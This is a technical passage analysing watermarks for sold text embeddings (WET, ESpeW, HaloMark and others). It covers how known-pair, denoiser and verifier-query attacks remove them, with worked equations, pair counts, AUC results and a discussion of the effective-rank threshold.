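Pairs would also expose the trigger words. The attacker could see which embeddings changed and look for words that occur only in those texts. If 1% of texts are marked and there are 20 trigger words, 10,000 pairs would include about 100 marked texts, or five for each word. The attacker could then avoid the watermark by buying embeddings only for texts without those words.

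ESpeW overwrites a fifth of the positions in each marked embedding with values from its target, so each marked pair would reveal part of the target. If the positions were random, ten pairs would reveal about 89% of the target's values.

### Solving for a secret matrix

A secret matrix changes each text's embedding differently, so subtracting the clean embedding from the watermarked one doesn't reveal the watermark, but the attacker can use the pairs to solve for the matrix's weights. The figures here are calculations, and no one appears to have tested them on WET.

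A general n × n matrix has n² unknown weights. Each pair gives n equations, one for each output dimension, so n independent pairs determine the matrix. With 1,536 dimensions, the attacker needs 1,536 pairs to find about 2.4 million weights. If the provider rescales each result to length 1, each pair gives one fewer equation, and the attacker needs 1,537 pairs.

WET's matrix is circulant, meaning that every row is a shifted copy of the first, so it has only n unknown weights. One exact pair gives n equations and can suffice in principle. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the original embedding is [0.7, 0.1, −0.5, −0.5] and the customer receives [−0.14, −0.69, −0.14, 0.69]. If the first row of the matrix is [a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄], the attacker has four equations:

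- 0.7a₁ + 0.1a₂ − 0.5a₃ − 0.5a₄ = −0.14
- 0.1a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃ + 0.7a₄ = −0.69
- −0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ + 0.7a₃ + 0.1a₄ = −0.14
- −0.5a₁ + 0.7a₂ + 0.1a₃ − 0.5a₄ = 0.69

The solution is approximately [0, 0.92, 0.46, 0]. WET's weights must add up to 1, so the attacker divides by the total and gets [0, 2/3, 1/3, 0], which is the provider's secret row. An attacker who has the whole matrix can reverse it on every purchased embedding and train a copy on the originals.

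In 1,536 dimensions, the attacker can solve the equations quickly by taking the Fourier transform of both embeddings and dividing one transform by the other. This fails if the original embedding's transform contains a zero, and it magnifies rounding errors where the transform is small, though those errors would be negligible for a typical embedding in single precision. If the two embeddings did not correspond exactly, perhaps because the provider had changed its model slightly, the attacker would need more pairs to average out the differences.

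Shuffling the matrix's rows into a secret order would stop the one-pair solution. But each row would still have only 25 nonzero weights among 1,536, so an attacker could solve for them with far fewer equations than unknowns. A common estimate is 2k·ln(n/k) equations for k nonzero weights among n, which gives about 206 pairs here. That estimate assumes uncorrelated dimensions, so an attacker might need more pairs with real embeddings.

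### How many pairs did real attacks need?

Researchers have measured this kind of recovery on secret transformations that protect stored search data. The simplest is a rotation, and the usual way to recover it is to solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) defines this problem as finding the rotation or reflection that brings the vectors in one set as close as possible to their partners in another.

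Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, applied the method to embeddings with 192 dimensions and a secret rotation. After estimating the rotation from known pairs, Kurilenko tried to match 400 other protected embeddings to the right documents among 10,000:

| Known pairs | Average similarity to the correct vector | Documents identified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% |
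| 192 | 1.00 | 100% |

Recovery became essentially exact at 192 pairs, one for each dimension, as the calculation predicts. About half as many pairs were enough to identify documents. An attacker who wants to remove the watermark from embeddings needs more accuracy than one who only wants to identify documents, since a similarity of 0.62 would be far below Sharma's limit of 0.95.

Nouyep and colleagues attacked three published schemes that give each group of users its own secret version of the embedding space. They fitted an ordinary least-squares map for models with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. With 200 to 400 pairs, they could undo the transformations well enough to recover 80% of the correct top ten search results. One of the schemes adds a constant part for each group, which they recovered from a single pair.

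The number of pairs an attacker needed hardly grew with the number of dimensions because embeddings don't use all their dimensions equally. In the 1,024-dimension model, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. An attacker can reverse a transformation fairly well by learning what it does in those directions.

Reproducing the secret transformation itself took more data. For the schemes with a separate secret map for each group, Nouyep and colleagues needed 500 pairs at 384 dimensions and between 1,200 and 1,800 at 1,024. Two of the schemes also add noise to the embeddings, which limited the accuracy of the recovery, but the attackers still reached the 80% mark with about the same number of pairs.

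Someone copying a service protected by a secret matrix may only need to reverse the watermark approximately, as long as the cleaned embeddings are still useful and no longer fit the provider's matrix.

### HaloMark: a new alteration for every embedding

HaloMark tries to leave the attacker with nothing to carry over from one pair to the next. Besides holding many pairs and knowing the algorithm, its attacker sees all the public data attached to each embedding. To watermark an embedding, the provider:

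1. draws a random 128-bit number for that embedding alone;
2. uses the secret key to compute a coarse summary of the embedding, consisting of eight numbers with four possible levels each;
3. generates a small pseudo-random change from the key, the random number and the summary, and adds it to the embedding;
4. puts the random number and the summary in a signed record that travels with the embedding.

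The verifier reads the record, regenerates the change and measures how strongly the embedding contains it. An attacker who subtracts a clean embedding from its watermarked version learns only that embedding's change.

In an earlier draft, the verifier recomputed the summary from the embedding it received. Rounding the values to four bits left a similarity of 0.96 but altered the summary for 62% of embeddings. The verifier then looked for the wrong change in those embeddings. Reading the summary from the signed record avoids this problem.

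The record follows C2PA, an industry standard for signed statements about where content came from. HaloMark is designed to help someone who receives an embedding confirm its source, not to detect copied models. A model trained on HaloMark embeddings would probably average out the pseudo-random changes, and its output would have no signed record.

The experiments assume that the watermark's key stays secret, but the published design leaves this unclear. Its formula derives the key from a hash of the signed record and a fixed label, and Sharma assumes that the attacker can see the record. If the hash is public and the formula has no other input, the attacker could compute the key and remove the watermark exactly.

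### How other designs fared against the same attacker

Sharma ran two known-pair attacks on several designs, using MiniLM, a small public embedding model with 384 dimensions. The first attack subtracts the alteration seen in known pairs. The second trains a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns from 100,000 pairs to turn a watermarked embedding back into a clean one. The last two columns give the AUC after each attack:

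| Design | Alteration depends on the embedding | Fresh random value | Subtraction | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One added direction | No | No | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Approximation of WET | No | No | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| HaloMark with a constant alteration | No | No | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Port of ESpeW | Yes | No | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| Port of SEAL, an image watermark | Yes | No | 71.2% | 55.0% |
| HaloMark | Yes | Yes | 99.99% | 99.7% |

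For designs that ignore the embedding's content, detection fell to chance under both attacks. The ESpeW and SEAL ports survived subtraction but not the denoiser, though their AUC was only about 71% before any attack. ESpeW's own test compares groups of texts, which can reveal a watermark too faint to detect in one embedding.

The WET row is weak evidence about WET because its scores come from an approximation. Sharma's port of WARDEN, which adds several secret directions, scored the same as the approximation under every attack in the comparison. This suggests that the approximation also adds directions. To undo WET itself, an attacker would have to solve for its matrix, and the comparison did not test that attack.

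Sharma also applied the published statistical tests for EmbMarker and WARDEN. The tests no longer detected EmbMarker's watermark after either attack, with p-values above 0.45. They still detected WARDEN's after the denoiser, but not after subtraction.

HaloMark's result on MiniLM held up against stronger attackers, including denoisers trained on up to a million pairs. When 32 holders of other keys pooled 800,000 pairs to attack a new key, the AUC was still 99.6%. The main denoiser left about 85% of the watermark's strength, even though it lowered similarity to the original embedding to 0.938, just below the 0.95 limit.

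### Effective rank

HaloMark did not work on every embedding model, and Sharma traced the difference to effective rank. This number describes how many directions the embeddings really use. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances along the principal components, it is

effective rank = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Four components with equal variances of 1 give 4²/4 = 4, so the embeddings use all four directions. If one component holds all the variance, the result is 1. Variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 100/42, or about 2.4. Dividing this by the number of dimensions, four, gives a ratio of about 0.6, which can be compared across models of different sizes.

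A low ratio helps a denoiser because when embeddings stay close to a few directions, it can detect and remove a change that points elsewhere. HaloMark therefore places its changes along the directions in which embeddings vary most. Sharma argues that if there are few such directions, the change becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between texts.

Sharma measured the ratio for eleven models and attacked each with a denoiser, keeping the results within the 0.95 similarity limit:

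| Model | Dimensions | Effective rank | Ratio | AUC after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 169 | 0.440 | 99.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 384 | 162 | 0.421 | 99.1% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 768 | 200 | 0.260 | 97.3% |
| MPNet | 768 | 197 | 0.256 | 98.7% |
| Multi-QA MPNet | 768 | 184 | 0.239 | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 512 | 101 | 0.197 | 99.1% |
| BGE-base | 768 | 139 | 0.180 | 60.2% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 122 | 0.159 | 70.6% |
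| E5-large | 1,024 | 162 | 0.158 | 59.4% |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 158 | 0.154 | 60.6% |
| GTE-large | 1,024 | 139 | 0.135 | 65.3% |

The watermark survived in the six models with ratios above about 0.19 but not in the five with lower ratios. For those five, training the denoiser on just ten pairs could reduce detection to chance, so limiting the number of leaked pairs would not help. Sharma tried six ways of placing the watermark, including rotating the embedding and pulling it towards secret anchor points, but none reached an AUC of 85% on any of those five models.

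### Does the threshold hold in general?

The pattern is striking, but the evidence for a threshold at 0.19 is limited. One author tested eleven models, and the threshold's position depends on two of them, CLIP at 0.197 and BGE-base at 0.180. CLIP kept the watermark in all five runs, but Sharma ran the attack on BGE-base only once. Five of the six successful models are similar sentence models from the Sentence-Transformers project, so something else they share could explain the result.

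Sharma does not derive the threshold. A simplified analysis predicts a minimum ratio of 0.18 for 384 dimensions, which is close to the observed threshold, but 0.09 for 768 dimensions. The formula is equivalent to requiring an effective rank of at least 69, whatever the number of dimensions. All eleven models meet that requirement, so the formula predicts none of the five failures.

The similarity limit may explain part of the difference. Suppose unrelated texts in some model have an average similarity of 0.8 because all embeddings share a common direction. Only 20% of an embedding's squared length then depends on the text. If the attacker keeps the shared part and the overall length unchanged, the similarity between the old and new text-dependent parts can fall to 0.75 before the similarity between the whole embeddings falls below 0.95. Without a shared direction, it could fall only to 0.95.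 The same limit would therefore let the attacker change the text-dependent part much more on some models than on others. Comparing models with equally strong shared directions could show whether effective rank matters on its own.

The paper is also inconsistent about the weaker models. One passage says that on these models the denoiser breaks the similarity limit before it defeats detection. But the reported AUC values are for embeddings that meet the limit and still escape detection.

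The ratio also depends on the texts. Nouyep and colleagues measured effective rank, which they call the participation ratio, on medical questions and answers. They found values of 54 for MiniLM, 53 for MPNet and 64 for GTE-large, or ratios of 0.14, 0.07 and 0.06. Sharma's figures for general web passages were two to four times as high. Taken literally, the threshold implies that HaloMark would fail on all three models for a medical collection, although some of the gap between the two studies could come from differences in how they computed the figure.

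Sharma tested four other collections, including one on nutrition and medicine, and the AUC after the denoiser attack stayed between 91% and 99.9%. A provider would still be wise to measure the ratio on the kind of text its customers use. Sharma tested eleven models, but not text-embedding-ada-002, the usual test model for these watermarks.

### What if the attacker can query the verifier?

HaloMark protects against attackers who have known pairs, but not against those who can submit embeddings to the verifier and see the result. If the verifier returns its numerical score, the attacker can repeatedly adjust an embedding to lower it. After 64 queries, Sharma's AUC was 0%, so every watermarked embedding scored below every unwatermarked one.

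Attacks were almost as damaging when the verifier gave only yes-or-no answers. With 20 queries, an attack called HopSkipJump made the verifier reject 98.6% of watermarked embeddings. The AUC was still 93%, because the attack stops once an embedding falls just below the verifier's cut-off, where it may still score higher than most unwatermarked ones. The AUC can therefore stay high even when the verifier misses most watermarked embeddings.

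This matters for one of HaloMark's proposed uses, in which a database admits only embeddings that pass the test, because anyone who can insert embeddings learns the verifier's decision. Sharma recommends allowing fewer than 100 queries a day for each key and source. If the attack needs 20 queries per embedding, one source could still remove the watermark from four embeddings a day, so the limit would slow large-scale removal without preventing it. Adding random noise to the decisions offers some protection, but in Sharma's test it cut the detection of genuine watermarks from 99% to 73%.

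Research on images shows that verifier queries can also expose a long-term secret. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) attacked a watermark hidden by the same secret rotation in every image. They added random noise to a watermarked vector, submitted each noisy version to the detector and analysed the ones that escaped detection. They recovered close approximations of the rotation at up to 16,384 dimensions. The attack took about d² queries for d dimensions, or about 268 million at the largest size. It did not require clean versions of the watermarked vectors.

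Their remedy was to change part of the transformation with every image, which resembles HaloMark's random value. The same attack then recovered almost nothing. Their security proof covers attackers who prepare all their queries in advance, but not those who choose each query after seeing the previous answer, as HopSkipJump does.
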